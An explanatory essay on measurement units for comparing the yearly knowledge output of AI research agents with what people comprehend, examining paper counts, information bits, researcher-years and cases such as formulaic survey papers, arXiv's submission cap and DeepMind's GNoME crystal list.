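# Choosing units for comparing human and machine knowledge output

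## What is compared, and what a unit must do

Knowledge output is what research yields, such as papers, proofs, results and ideas. Scholars have measured it for decades, mostly by counting papers and citations, to compare scientists, universities and countries. Machines now write papers and proofs too, so we can also compare how much knowledge machines produce in a year with how much people come to comprehend in a year. The size of the gap depends on the unit, or the kind of item counted. For example, DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, describes a single release of mathematics by OpenAI in October 2026 as 722 manuscripts, as 372 families of results and as the yield of about 4,000 open problems put to a machine.

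The machines are mostly language models, programs that learn patterns from large amounts of text and then write text, computer code or mathematics on request. An AI research agent is a language model with added software that lets it search the literature, write and run code, read the output, draft a paper and go back when something fails. The AI Scientist, an agent from the company Sakana AI, takes a machine-learning project from an idea to a draft paper and a simulated review. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) puts its cost at roughly $15 a paper; another agent, FARS, produced 100 papers in 228 hours. Agents that work on mathematics often write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A successful check establishes that the conclusion, as written in Lean, follows. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni,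 2026) points out that a proof can pass this check without any person having understood the argument.

### Production and comprehension

Production is the number of items of the chosen kind that machines issue in a year. Comprehension is the number that people come to understand in the same year. For most of the history of science, one count could roughly stand for both. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) explains that nobody could confirm a result except by reading it, so the people who checked it came to understand it. Journals have always printed papers that hardly anyone read, but at least one person had worked through each established result. A machine can confirm a result without anyone reading it. AlphaGeometry, a program that proves geometry theorems, solved one Olympiad problem in more than a hundred deduction steps, many of which its developers called "extremely tedious to a human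 reader".

Comprehension in this sense belongs to a community. Heidari and Mohseni require that understanding be shared among people who can explain a claim, challenge it and teach others to do the same, but not that every scientist understand everything. On their view, a proof can count as comprehended even if most mathematicians never look at it.

Both quantities are flows, or amounts per year, whereas a stock is the amount accumulated by a given date. *Autocatalytic knowledge dynamics in the AI era* (2026), an account of how a civilisation's knowledge grows, measures a stock, the total memory that objects take up in a knowledge base. Comparing a flow with a stock gives a number that mostly reflects the length of the period. Machine output, for example, looks small when one year of it is compared with everything mathematicians know, and enormous when a decade of it is compared with one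 year's reading.

The stocks also behave differently. An archive of machine proofs keeps its size, while human comprehension shrinks as people retire and forget, unless they pass it on. When machines produce more than people absorb, the unabsorbed remainder grows every year, even if neither rate increases. That growth also hinders research. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) lists among the known obstacles that an expanding frontier leaves each researcher with more to absorb before contributing anything.

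Output also differs from the effort that went into it, and companies often publish figures about effort. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour, and the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of model time a day at list prices. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result in the October release took about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. These figures measure inputs. An agent can run all day and find nothing, and a better agent might find the same theorem in a tenth of the time, which would reduce the input without changing the output. OpenAI concedes that easily gathered indicators, such as the amount of code its teams write, have an uncertain relation to research progress.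 DeBardeleben goes further and calls model throughput a poor measure of scientific capacity, because a laboratory could run agents for millions of hours and get little from them if it lacks the experimental and reviewing capacity to handle what they propose.

Hours of reading are also an input on the human side. *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (2026), an essay on AI agents in social science, estimates that a researcher needs two to three weeks to read and synthesise 100 to 200 papers, whereas an agent drafts a thematic synthesis in under ten minutes. The ratio of these times does not show that the agent is several hundred times faster at the same work, because "coverage is not comprehension", as the essay puts it. The researcher finishes with a grasp of the field, while the agent's output is a document.

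### The gap ratio

The gap ratio puts the two flows into one number:

gap ratio = machine production per year ÷ human comprehension per year, both counted in the same unit

At a ratio of 1 people take in as much as machines issue. At 10 they take in a tenth as much.

The condition about the unit follows from the definition of measurement. *History and Philosophy of Measurement* (Michell, 2004) defines measuring as estimating the ratio between a magnitude of an attribute and a unit of that same attribute. Dividing production by comprehension therefore gives a pure number only if both are measured in the same unit, so that the unit cancels. If machines issue 1,000 papers while people absorb 60 results, the quotient is a rate of about 17 papers per result. This rate is unstable because it would double to about 33 if the machines split every paper in two, although nobody would have produced or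 learned anything more.

A common unit is still not enough if the scale lacks a true zero, because "twice as much" means nothing on such a scale. The encyclopedia article *Measurement and Measurement Theory* illustrates this with temperature. The number in 90°F is twice that in 45°F, but the same temperatures in Celsius are 32.2 and 7.2, a ratio above four. Quality scores, such as grades from one to four stars, have the same defect, since no one has shown that a four-star paper contains twice as much as a two-star paper. Plain counts do have a true zero, which is a large part of their appeal.

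An invented example shows how much a comparison can depend on which plain count is used. In one month, machines issue 1,000 papers containing 300 correct results, 60 distinct ideas and 3 findings that would change somebody's decision. In the same month, people read nothing else and absorb 100 of the papers, 60 of the results, 30 of the ideas and all 3 of the findings.

| Unit (invented figures, one month) | Machines issue | People absorb | Gap ratio | Left over |
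|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 900 |
| Correct results | 300 | 60 | 5 | 240 |
| Distinct ideas | 60 | 30 | 2 | 30 |
| Findings that would change a decision | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

All four ratios correctly describe the same month. After a year at this pace, 10,800 papers are unread, but nobody has missed a finding that mattered to a decision.

The ratio falls from row to row because the readers in the example choose well. If they had picked their 100 papers at random, and each item had appeared in only one paper, they would on average have met 30 results, 6 ideas and 0.3 findings, and the gap ratio would have been 10 in every row. A low ratio in the more valuable units therefore depends on some way of finding the valuable items, and that search also takes time. The ratio doesn't have to fall, since people who read whatever was easiest could keep up rather well in papers but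 badly in ideas.

### Five demands that conflict

A good unit must be countable, and a second person who repeats the count should get the same number. It must apply to both human and machine output. It should also be hard to inflate, its totals should be meaningful, and it should track something people value.

Items that outsiders can see, such as papers, are the easiest to count. The Leiden Manifesto (Hicks, Wouters et al., 2015), which sets out ten principles for using research metrics, treats simplicity as a virtue because it lets others see how an evaluator arrived at a number, but it warns that simplistic metrics distort the record. It gives the example of a national assessment that counted articles in indexed journals. The count was easy to repeat, but it missed most of the work of a group of European historians, who got a poor rating because they wrote books.

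The requirement that a unit apply to both sides is stricter than it looks. Tokens, the word fragments companies use to measure a language model's work, suit a machine, but no reader comprehends tokens. A paper works better because one party can write it and another can read it. Even then, "absorbed" needs a definition, because a reference list doesn't show whether its author studied a paper or glanced at the abstract. Heidari and Mohseni propose that authors list the core references they have read and understood separately from the ones they have only skimmed. Until a practice like this becomes normal, nobody can determine the human side of the ratio from published papers.

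Australia is the standard example of inflated paper counts. In the 1990s its government funded university research by a formula based largely on the number of papers, and by 2000 a refereed paper was worth about A$800, or US$480, to the university. Hicks and Wouters report that the number of papers rose and that the papers appeared in less-cited journals. Those papers still took somebody months of work. Kong and colleagues put the cost of an automated paper at $15, so a university funded by a similar formula would receive about thirty times that cost for each one a journal accepted.

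A unit should add up sensibly, but one of the best-known measures in science, the h-index, does not. A scientist has an h-index of *h* when *h* of their papers have at least *h* citations each. In *The inconsistency of the h-index* (2011), Waltman and van Eck imagine scientist X with an h-index of nine and scientist Y with seven. Over the next five years, both keep publishing at the same rate and exactly double their papers and citations. X rises to twelve and Y to fourteen, so their order reverses even though their relative improvement was identical. *Towards a new crown indicator* (2010) states a related requirement, called consistency, that adding the same publication to two sets should never change how the indicator ranks them. The gap ratio only requires that twelve monthly totals add up to the yearly total. Counts of distinct ideas fail even this if an idea from March turns up again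 in June, because the monthly totals count it twice and the yearly total counts it once.

That leaves value, which the evidence on AI suggests the convenient units measure poorly. Castellacci and colleagues review at least five measures of research productivity and find that they do not rise and fall together. Papers per researcher have risen sharply with AI use, by 23.7 to 89.3 percent in one analysis of 2.1 million preprints, depending on field and background. AI-assisted work draws a growing share of citations, and controlled experiments on writing and coding show clear gains. Measures of novelty and disruption show no similar rise, and breakthroughs have not kept pace with the volume of papers. Castellacci and colleagues conclude that the indicators that rise with AI are the easiest for academic evaluation to count, while those that reflect social value stay flat.

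The requirements for a unit seem to conflict inherently. An item is easy to count when a clerk or a program can recognise it by its form, but a machine can then produce items just to match that form, which makes the count easier to inflate. Value is hard to add up because an item's worth depends on what people already have. If either of two findings would be enough to stop the same drug trial, together they still change only one decision. Measuring value also makes it harder to find a unit that fits both humans and machines, since a machine can produce a proof but cannot by itself ensure that people understand it.

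### The weighting problem

Hicks and Wouters respond to such conflicts by recommending a suite of indicators, arguing that a single one invites gaming. For the gap ratio, this would mean reporting several ratios side by side, as in the table above. Many readers will still want one number, and even items counted in the same unit are unequal. A proof of a famous conjecture and a small improvement to a known bound each count as one correct result, so the items need weights to be summed fairly.

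The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a manual for people who build country rankings, states that "weights are essentially value judgements", whichever statistical or participatory method an analyst uses to set them. Using a plain count is also a value judgement, because it gives every item a weight of one.

English research funding relies on such judgements. Panels of assessors grade university research from one star to four, and a formula converts the grades into money. The current formula, set out in UKRI's *Mainstream quality-related research (QR) funding technical guide*, calculates a quality score as four times the proportion of four-star research plus the proportion of three-star research. Lower grades add nothing. Radcliffe's *The history and future of QR funding for research* records how the weights for four-, three- and two-star research have changed,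 from 9, 3 and 1 in 2010–11 to 3, 1 and 0 in 2012–13, then 4, 1 and 0 from 2015–16.

Changing the weights can reverse the ranking of two departments even when their research stays the same. Suppose department A has 30 percent of its work at four stars, 20 percent at three and 50 percent at two, while department B has 20, 55 and 25 percent. With the 2010–11 weights, A scores 3.8 and B scores 3.7. With the 2012–13 weights, A scores 1.1 and B scores 1.15. With the weights in force since 2015–16, A scores 1.4 and B scores 1.35.

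The gap ratio is just as sensitive. Suppose that 10 of the 300 correct results in the invented month are major and 290 are minor, and that people absorb 60 results, including 8 of the major ones. If every result counts once, the ratio is 5. If a major result counts as ten minor ones, production comes to 390 and comprehension to 132, and the ratio drops to about 3. If a major result counts as a hundred minor ones, the ratio is about 1.5.

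Adding the rows of the table would be worse, since a new idea usually sits inside a correct result that sits inside a paper, and the sum would count the idea three times. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* warns of this kind of double counting when an index includes overlapping indicators.

Someone has to supply the weights. In one method in the *Handbook*, experts spread a fixed number of points over the indicators, but the task overwhelms them if there are more than ten or twelve. No panel could weigh thousands of machine results that way. Experts would also have to understand a result to decide whether it is major, and no one has understood the unabsorbed results. A machine could do the weighing instead, but Kong and colleagues, whose survey runs to June 2026, found that even the leading models could not judge novelty reliably.

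## Papers as the unit

A research paper is a set of claims, with the methods and evidence behind them, that has passed some form of screening. Papers became the standard unit largely because they are public, dated and signed, and databases already list them. Narayanan and Kapoor add in *Could AI slow science?* that universities judge researchers by what they publish because progress is hard to measure. Many scientists need a certain number of peer-reviewed papers to get a job or tenure.

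A paper count is a count of acceptance decisions, and what acceptance means depends on where the paper appears. arXiv is the world's largest server for preprints, the papers that authors post before peer review. Its volunteer moderators check that a submission is scholarly in form and of interest to its field, but they do not referee it. Journals and conferences send papers to reviewers, who judge the methods and the contribution. Reviewers seldom repeat the work and, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, they do not examine the code, which holds much of the science in computational research.

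### A paper has no fixed size

In 1981 the journalist William Broad wrote about the "least publishable unit", the smallest amount of work that will make a paper. In a practice known as salami slicing, a researcher with enough findings for one substantial paper can divide them into two that each meet this minimum, doubling the number of papers without adding any findings.

The effect of slicing papers on the gap ratio depends on who slices them. Suppose a paper takes an hour to read, with 20 minutes for the background and methods and 40 for the findings. If its author splits the findings into two papers, each takes 40 minutes, because both repeat the background and methods. People with 100 hours a month can read 100 whole papers or 150 halves. If machines go from issuing 1,000 whole papers a month to 2,000 halves, the ratio rises from 10 to about 13. The larger number of papers people can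 read offsets most of the doubling in output. The remaining rise reflects a real loss, since 150 halves contain only as many findings as 75 whole papers. But if only the machines slice, and people mostly read whole papers by other people, the ratio doubles to about 20.

Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, found something close to slicing on a large scale in papers that use the US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey. The survey collects data from around 10,000 people in each two-year cycle through interviews, examinations and tests. Its latest release covers more than 700 variables, which free software can feed straight into an analysis. Suchak and colleagues searched for papers that link a single predictor, such as vitamin D in the blood, to a single health condition, and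 found 341 in 147 journals. An average of four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 by 9 October.

Seven hundred variables form about 245,000 pairs, each a possible paper of this type, and swapping predictor and outcome doubles that number. One paper in the sample treats C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, as a predictor, and another treats it as an outcome. Two journals accepted papers that one research group had submitted at the same time, one linking body shape to calcium deposits in the aorta and the other linking it to cognitive impairment.

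Here the slicing also made the findings less reliable. Twenty-eight of the papers reported a link with depression. By convention, a link counts as statistically significant if chance would produce one at least as strong less than 5 percent of the time. A team that tested 28 irrelevant predictors would expect one or two to appear significant by chance, so it should apply a stricter threshold. Authors who each test one predictor have no obvious reason to do so. When Suchak and colleagues corrected for all 28 tests, only 13 links remained significant. The correction is debatable, as they acknowledge, because nobody knows how many hypotheses researchers tried. If many failed tests went unpublished, the proper threshold would be even stricter.

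The evidence that AI caused this surge is circumstantial. Suchak and colleagues point to its timing, how similar the papers are and how easy they are to automate, and they suspect paper mills, which sell manuscripts to clients. General growth in health-data research does not explain the surge. *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* found that repeated analyses of the same survey rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the number of papers using the survey only doubled.

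### Cheaper writing

Language models first made papers easier to produce by helping people write them. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the analysis of 2.1 million preprints that Castellacci and colleagues cite. The preprints date from January 2018 to June 2024 and come from arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities). To detect machine assistance, the team had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared the word frequencies of the two versions. They counted an author as an adopter from the first paper whose abstract resembled the rewritten ones. They then compared each adopter's monthly output before and after that point with the output of similar authors who had not adopted.

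Adopters' output rose by 36.2 percent on arXiv, 52.9 percent on bioRxiv and 59.8 percent on SSRN, relative to the comparison group. The largest increase, 89.3 percent, was among bioRxiv authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, and the smallest was among arXiv authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. This suggests that the models save the most time for people who write in a second language. Some of the extra papers may therefore report sound results that their authors would otherwise have published late or never, in which case part of the increase would be real growth in knowledge output.

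The same data also give reason to doubt the quality of the extra papers. Kusumegi and colleagues scored the complexity of each text by the length of its sentences and words, and took publication in a peer-reviewed venue by June 2024 as a sign of quality. More complex papers were more likely to be published if they showed no signs of machine assistance, but less likely if they did. The same reversal appeared in 7,243 submissions to a leading machine-learning conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), where they used reviewers' scores to measure quality. Editors and readers had used polished prose as a rough first check on a paper, but it is now a misleading sign of quality in assisted papers.

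None of this proves that the models caused the extra output, as Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers chose when to adopt the models, and someone in a productive spell posts more papers, so the detector has more chances to flag one. The detector also covers only abstracts and probably misses heavily edited model-written text. The data end in mid-2024, before models could do much of the research itself, so the figures probably understate the present effect. Castellacci and colleagues cite a larger study, of 41.3 million papers, in which researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers while the range of topics shrank.

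### Papers without a human author

The AI Scientist, Sakana AI's research agent, automates the research as well as the writing. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes its latest version. A user supplies a broad topic in machine learning, where experiments run entirely on computers. The system drafts research proposals, searches the literature and drops ideas too similar to existing work. It then writes and runs code for many variants of an experiment at once, fixes some of the failures and develops the most promising variants further. Finally, it plots the results, writes a paper with citations in conference format and reviews it.

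With the organisers' consent, the team submitted three of these papers to a workshop on negative results at ICLR in 2025. The reviewers, who assessed 43 papers in all, knew that some came from a machine but not which ones. Only one of the three scored above the average threshold for acceptance, with 6, 7 and 6. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted it, but the team withdrew it, as agreed beforehand.

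The workshop was relatively easy to get into. It accepted 70 percent of submissions, against 32 percent at the main conference, and the team's own researchers judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. People had also picked the most promising outputs at each stage, checking that the idea fitted the workshop, the code worked and the formatting was correct. The success rate of one in three therefore makes the system look better than it was. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist quoted in Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn't ready*, said that a mediocre graduate student would do as well. Machines have improved since then, and Yamada and colleagues found that newer models produced better papers, at least according to their automated reviewer.

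The price matters more for the count than the scores do. Jeff Clune, one of the system's developers, told Scientific American that the accepted paper took up to 15 hours and cost around $140. Schneider estimated that a graduate student might need a full semester to write a first workshop paper. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025) reports an independent test of the 2024 version of the system, which started from code written by people. Seven manuscripts cost $42, or $6 each, plus about 3.5 hours of human work per manuscript. The testers thought the quality was relatively low.

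At $140 a paper, $1 million buys about 7,000 machine papers. The number of machine papers in a year and any gap ratio measured in papers then depend mainly on how much people are willing to spend.

### Production and progress

Paper counts were a doubtful guide to progress even before machines wrote papers. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a "production-progress paradox", which Castellacci and colleagues call the production-progress gap. The yearly number of papers grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress held steady or slowed by available measures.

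Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence comes from citations. One study counts a paper as disruptive if later papers cite it without also citing the work it built on. By this measure, the number of disruptive papers has stayed roughly constant, so their share of all papers has fallen. Other evidence comes from Nobel Prizes. Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked scientists to compare prize-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s, and the scientists rated the earlier ones about as important as the later ones. Matt Clancy found that 90 percent of the discoveries honoured in 1970 had appeared within the previous 20 years, compared with 50 percent of those honoured in 2015. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite signs that the number of new ideas has grown more slowly than the number of papers.

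All these measures have flaws, as Narayanan and Kapoor concede. Citation habits change, and the disruption measure does not count AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as disruptive. The longer wait for a Nobel Prize could mean that discoveries take longer to win recognition. Together the measures are good evidence that progress per paper has fallen, but it is less clear whether total progress has slowed. If a paper from 2015 represents less progress than one from 1900, counts from the two years are not really in the same unit, whether or not total progress has slowed.

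Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that producing more papers slows progress. Researchers can read only so many papers a year. When too many appear, they favour those that already have many citations, and unfamiliar ideas are less likely to be read. Career incentives add to the problem because a breakthrough may take years and yield only one paper. Vincent Larivière, who studies scholarly publishing, says in *AI research papers are getting better, and it's a big problem* (Dzieza, 2026) that we need more science, but he questions whether we need more papers. He says that counting papers has drawn researchers towards small, tractable problems that are sure to yield something publishable.

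### Whether a selective venue can rescue the count

Papers still have two advantages. First, people and machines both produce them, so the same count seems to work for both. *The AI Scientist*, the 2024 paper that introduced the system of that name, gives a related reason for having a machine write papers: until something better comes along, they are how its work can join the rest of science. Second, an analyst can ignore raw output and count only the papers that selective venues accept.

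The first advantage is limited because readers can't tell from a paper who or what wrote it. Castellacci and colleagues report that only 1.5 percent of medical manuscripts disclose help from a language model, and Yanan Sui, a workshop chair for ICLR 2026, told Scientific American that journals and conferences usually lack reliable tools for detecting it. It is also hard to tell what people read. Kusumegi and colleagues obtained records of 246 million views and downloads from arXiv, but these show only what people opened.

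The second advantage depends on how well reviewers filter. In 2021, NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, sent about a tenth of its submissions to two committees. According to the figures in Yamada and colleagues, if one committee's decisions are taken as correct, the other rejected 52 percent of the papers it should have accepted and accepted 17 percent of those it should have rejected. Suppose a venue with these error rates receives 1,000 papers, of which 300 deserve acceptance, and then receives another 4,000 from machines, none of which deserve it.

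| Invented submissions, NeurIPS error rates | Deserving papers accepted | Undeserving papers accepted | Total accepted | Deserving share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machine papers | 144 of 300 | 119 of 700 | 263 | 55% |
| After the machine papers | 144 of 300 | 799 of 4,700 | 943 | 15% |

The count of accepted papers more than triples, although the number of deserving ones stays the same. The example assumes that every machine paper is undeserving, which is too harsh and will become more so as models improve. But the count rises even if reviewers get no worse, because a filter that works tolerably when 30 percent of submissions are good works badly when only 6 percent are.

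Authors can also resubmit rejected papers. If an undeserving paper has a 17 percent chance at each venue, and the decisions are independent, it has about a 61 percent chance of getting into at least one of five. A machine can revise the paper between submissions. *AppliedScientist* (2026) describes a system that takes a paper through five rounds of automated review, with new experiments, for about $65. In four of its examples, the revisions fixed 21 of 28 weaknesses in execution but only one of six in the underlying idea. Even so, the system's own automated reviewer raised its score for three of the four papers.

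Machines could do the reviewing too, but the reviewer that Yamada and colleagues built would make this problem worse. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on accepted and rejected papers, was 66 percent on papers from 2025, the same as the human committees'. But it accepted 52 percent of the papers that the conference had rejected, three times the human rate. In the example above, it would accept more than 2,400 undeserving papers. A stricter reviewer would accept fewer of them but would also reject more good papers.

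A venue can instead limit how much it handles, as arXiv did on 1 October 2026. Each submitter may now send in up to two papers per calendar month and have up to three under consideration at a time. In arXiv's announcement of the cap, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) explains that there used to be a practical limit to how fast anyone could produce papers, which AI has put in doubt. Monthly submissions doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again in two years, to 40,363. Gault (2026), a reporter for 404 Media, quotes arXiv's complaint about "thin papers of narrow scope" and salami papers. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told him that a fairly small proportion of authors were taking up a disproportionate share of the moderators' time.

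The cap has not yet reduced the total. In October arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month is too short to judge the policy, but the effect may be modest, because two papers a month is still 24 a year, more than most researchers write. The limit also applies only to the person who submits a paper, so large teams can take turns submitting, as the blogger telescoper (2026) notes.

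If the cap works, it will change what the count measures. Avasthi (2026), a critic of the policy, objects that the amount of science entering the record each month will depend on the moderators' capacity rather than on how much science people do. This is debatable as a criticism of arXiv, since the moderators are volunteers and somebody has to screen the papers, but it is right about measurement and applies to any venue with a fixed number of places. Such a venue would accept 263 papers whether it received the 1,000 submissions in the example or the 5,000, so the count would look stable however much the machines produced. A cap also gives authors a reason to put more into each paper, so a paper from before October 2026 may contain less than one from after it.

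Paper counts measure screening work reasonably well, because someone has to deal with each submission whatever it contains. The 40,363 papers that arXiv received in September generated almost 9,000 support tickets for its staff and moderators, one for every four or five papers.

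## Words, bits, researcher time and cost as units

A paper can contain one finding or ten, but words, bits, researcher hours and dollars at least have a fixed size. An analyst can also use them for any kind of research, from a theorem to a drug trial.

### Words and bits

Salami slicing doesn't inflate a word count much, because an author who splits a paper in two adds only the words of the repeated background. But padding does inflate it, and padding a paper with a language model costs almost nothing. A clumsy proof would also count as more knowledge than a concise proof of the same theorem, because it is longer.

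The bit seems a better unit than the word because predictable text counts for little. In the mathematician Claude Shannon's 1948 theory, a less likely message carries more information, and news that everyone expected carries almost none. A message with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits. The result of a fair coin toss has a probability of 1/2, so it carries one bit. The name of the winner among eight evenly matched runners carries three bits, because 8 is 2³.

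Shannon wanted to know how much a telephone or telegraph line could transmit, and he deliberately left meaning out. English is predictable, so each character carries about one bit of information given the ones before it, while a character drawn at random from 26 letters and a space carries about 4.75. A page of random characters therefore contains nearly five times as much information as a page of a physics journal. The theory also ignores importance. A trial that settles whether a cancer drug works yields one bit if the odds were even beforehand, the same as a coin toss.

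Bits work worst as a unit in mathematics. A theorem follows from its axioms, so anyone who was certain of the axioms and reasoned perfectly would already give it a probability of 1, and log₂(1) is zero. Yet people learn from proofs. Mathematicians had known since 1876 that 2⁶⁷ − 1 was not prime, but nobody could name its factors until 1903, when Frank Nelson Cole showed that it equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. Cole's result carried no bits by this measure, because a number's factors follow from the number itself.

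The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka called this the "scandal of deduction". On Shannon's measure, for example, all the theorems in OpenAI's October 2026 release add up to zero bits. To address the problem, Hintikka distinguished two kinds of information. Depth information is what a perfect reasoner would get from the premises, and no proof can add to it. Surface information grows when a real reasoner discovers that something that looked possible is contradictory. But Hintikka's measure of surface information still assigns zero to every inference in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not", although some of these inferences are extremely hard to find.

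### Ten bits per second

Bits can also quantify the human side of the gap ratio. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, roughly a hundred-millionth of the rate at which the senses take in data. One of their examples is a skilled typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute. At five characters per word, that is 10 keystrokes a second, or about 10 bits per second at about one bit per character.

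*More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (2026) explains that this rate measures how much uncertainty about a task's outcome a person removes each second. When someone types, the choice of key counts because it changes the text, but pressing the key harder or blinking between keystrokes does not, so the estimate leaves out most of what a body does. According to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but thought that including unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates.

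Suppose machines produce a billion words a day. At six characters per word, including the space, and one bit per character, that is 6 billion bits. A person who processes 10 bits per second for eight hours gets through 288,000 bits. Simple division then seems to show that about 21,000 people would have to read full-time to keep up.

But the typist's rate has little to do with comprehension, since a good typist can copy a manuscript without following its argument. At 10 bits per second, a 3,000-character page of mathematics takes five minutes, but understanding it can take a week. In other cases the rate is far too low, because a reader can dismiss an irrelevant paper from its title or skip all but the one new sentence in a long report. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

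The result is even less meaningful if the machine's bits are the kind that computers store and send. Computers usually store a plain English character in eight bits, so using file sizes would multiply the answer by eight. Zimmer (2024), reporting on the estimate for the New York Times, notes that high-definition video streams at about 5 million bits per second. Dividing the estimate by that rate implies that viewers take in one part in 500,000 of a film, yet most can follow the plot.

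### Eight hundred years of crystals

Researcher time is a more natural unit for research. Dividing a machine's output by what a person produces in a year gives the equivalent years of human work. The answer depends on the choice of people and output.

In November 2023, Google DeepMind announced 2.2 million new crystals. *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023) described them as "equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge". The team found them using GNoME, a neural network that predicts whether a crystal is stable, meaning that it would not decompose into other compounds with lower energy. They generated candidates by altering known crystals or starting from chemical formulas, used GNoME to select the promising ones, and checked those with standard quantum-mechanical calculations. They then trained GNoME on the results for the next round.

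Merchant and Cubuk do not show how they got 800 years, but they say that earlier computational methods had helped discover 28,000 new materials over the previous decade. At 2,800 a year, 2.2 million materials would take 786 years. If that was the calculation, the 800 years refer to other people's computer predictions, not laboratory work.

It also compares unlike things. The 28,000 crystals raised the number of known stable ones from 20,000 to 48,000. The 2.2 million were stable compared with what was known before the project, but most lost that status once GNoME found even more stable competitors. About 380,000 remained stable, which is 136 years' worth at 2,800 a year.

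Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, asked whether even these were discoveries. As experimental chemists, they wanted a new material to be novel, credible and useful, and they found "scant evidence" of compounds that were all three. On usefulness, they counted 18,138 compounds of promethium, actinium and protactinium, radioactive elements available only in minute quantities. A ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of actinium. Another 23,529 entries contained technetium, neptunium or plutonium. The two groups make up 11 percent of the list.

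Cheetham and Seshadri's main objection, on grounds of both novelty and credibility, was that GNoME often gives similar atoms separate places in a crystal. Zirconium and hafnium, for example, have virtually identical chemistry. A calculation at absolute zero can assign each its own sites, but at the temperatures chemists use to make crystals, the two would almost certainly mix at random. The supposedly new compound then turns out to have a known structure with a mixture of atoms. Cheetham and Seshadri drew ten entries at random and matched all ten to structures in the main database of experimental crystals. They concluded that GNoME's developers had reported a list of proposed compounds but no new materials.

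Ten entries are a small sample. If a quarter of the list had no known counterpart, a random ten would include none of those about one time in eighteen. A new composition within a known structure can also be a real discovery. Cheetham and Seshadri themselves expected some of the 380,000 compounds to be strikingly novel and thought the underlying approach was sound. According to Silicon Republic, a DeepMind spokesperson said the company stood by "all claims" in its paper.

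Later work on a larger scale has mostly supported the objection about mixing. In *Learning Crystallographic Disorder* (2025), Jakob, Walsh and colleagues trained a classifier on experimental crystals to predict from a formula whether different elements would share sites. It was 90 percent accurate on crystals outside its training data. It predicted such disorder in 80 to 84 percent of GNoME's compounds, compared with 39 to 47 percent of those in the Materials Project, an older database. They warn that the prediction for GNoME is uncertain because its formulas differ a lot from the training data, and they still consider GNoME very useful.

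Part of the difference arises because GNoME's list is weighted towards compounds of four or more elements, which are more prone to disorder. But *AI-Driven Expansion and Application of the Alexandria Database* (2025) compares only three-element compounds and still finds predicted disorder in 59 to 65 percent of GNoME's, against 35 to 39 percent of Alexandria's. *Autonomous discovery of new structure-plausibility laws for explainable and rapid crystal diagnosis* (2026) reports calculations of the energy needed to rearrange the atoms. The arrangements were interchangeable below 300 kelvin, about room temperature, in 18 of 23 GNoME crystals but in none of the ten experimental crystals. The 23 came from entries that had already failed a plausibility test, so the proportion does not apply to the whole list.

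If Jakob and colleagues' rates are applied to GNoME and to the earlier predictions alike, the 800 years shrink again.

| GNoME crystals counted | Number | Earlier predictions per year | Equivalent years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable compared with crystals known before | 2.2 million | 2,800 | 786 |
| Still stable after GNoME's other finds | 380,000 | 2,800 | 136 |
| Also expected to be ordered | 61,000–76,000 | 1,500–1,700 | 41–45 |

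The estimate in the last row is rough because it assumes that all the earlier predictions resemble those in the Materials Project. Forty years' worth of prediction would still be a remarkable yield for one project, but none of the rows measures how many of the crystals chemists can make.

Merchant and Cubuk offered two kinds of laboratory evidence. First, other teams had independently made 736 of the crystals, which shows that some predictions were right but gives no success rate, because nobody knows how many of the others chemists had tried and failed to make. Second, the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, reportedly made 41 new materials. After other chemists re-examined the measurements and concluded that none was new, the A-Lab team issued a correction. The corrected paper is *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues,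 2023), whose title originally had "novel" instead of "inorganic". It reports 36 successes from 57 targets, explaining that the targets were new to the laboratory's software and that partly disordered versions count as successes.

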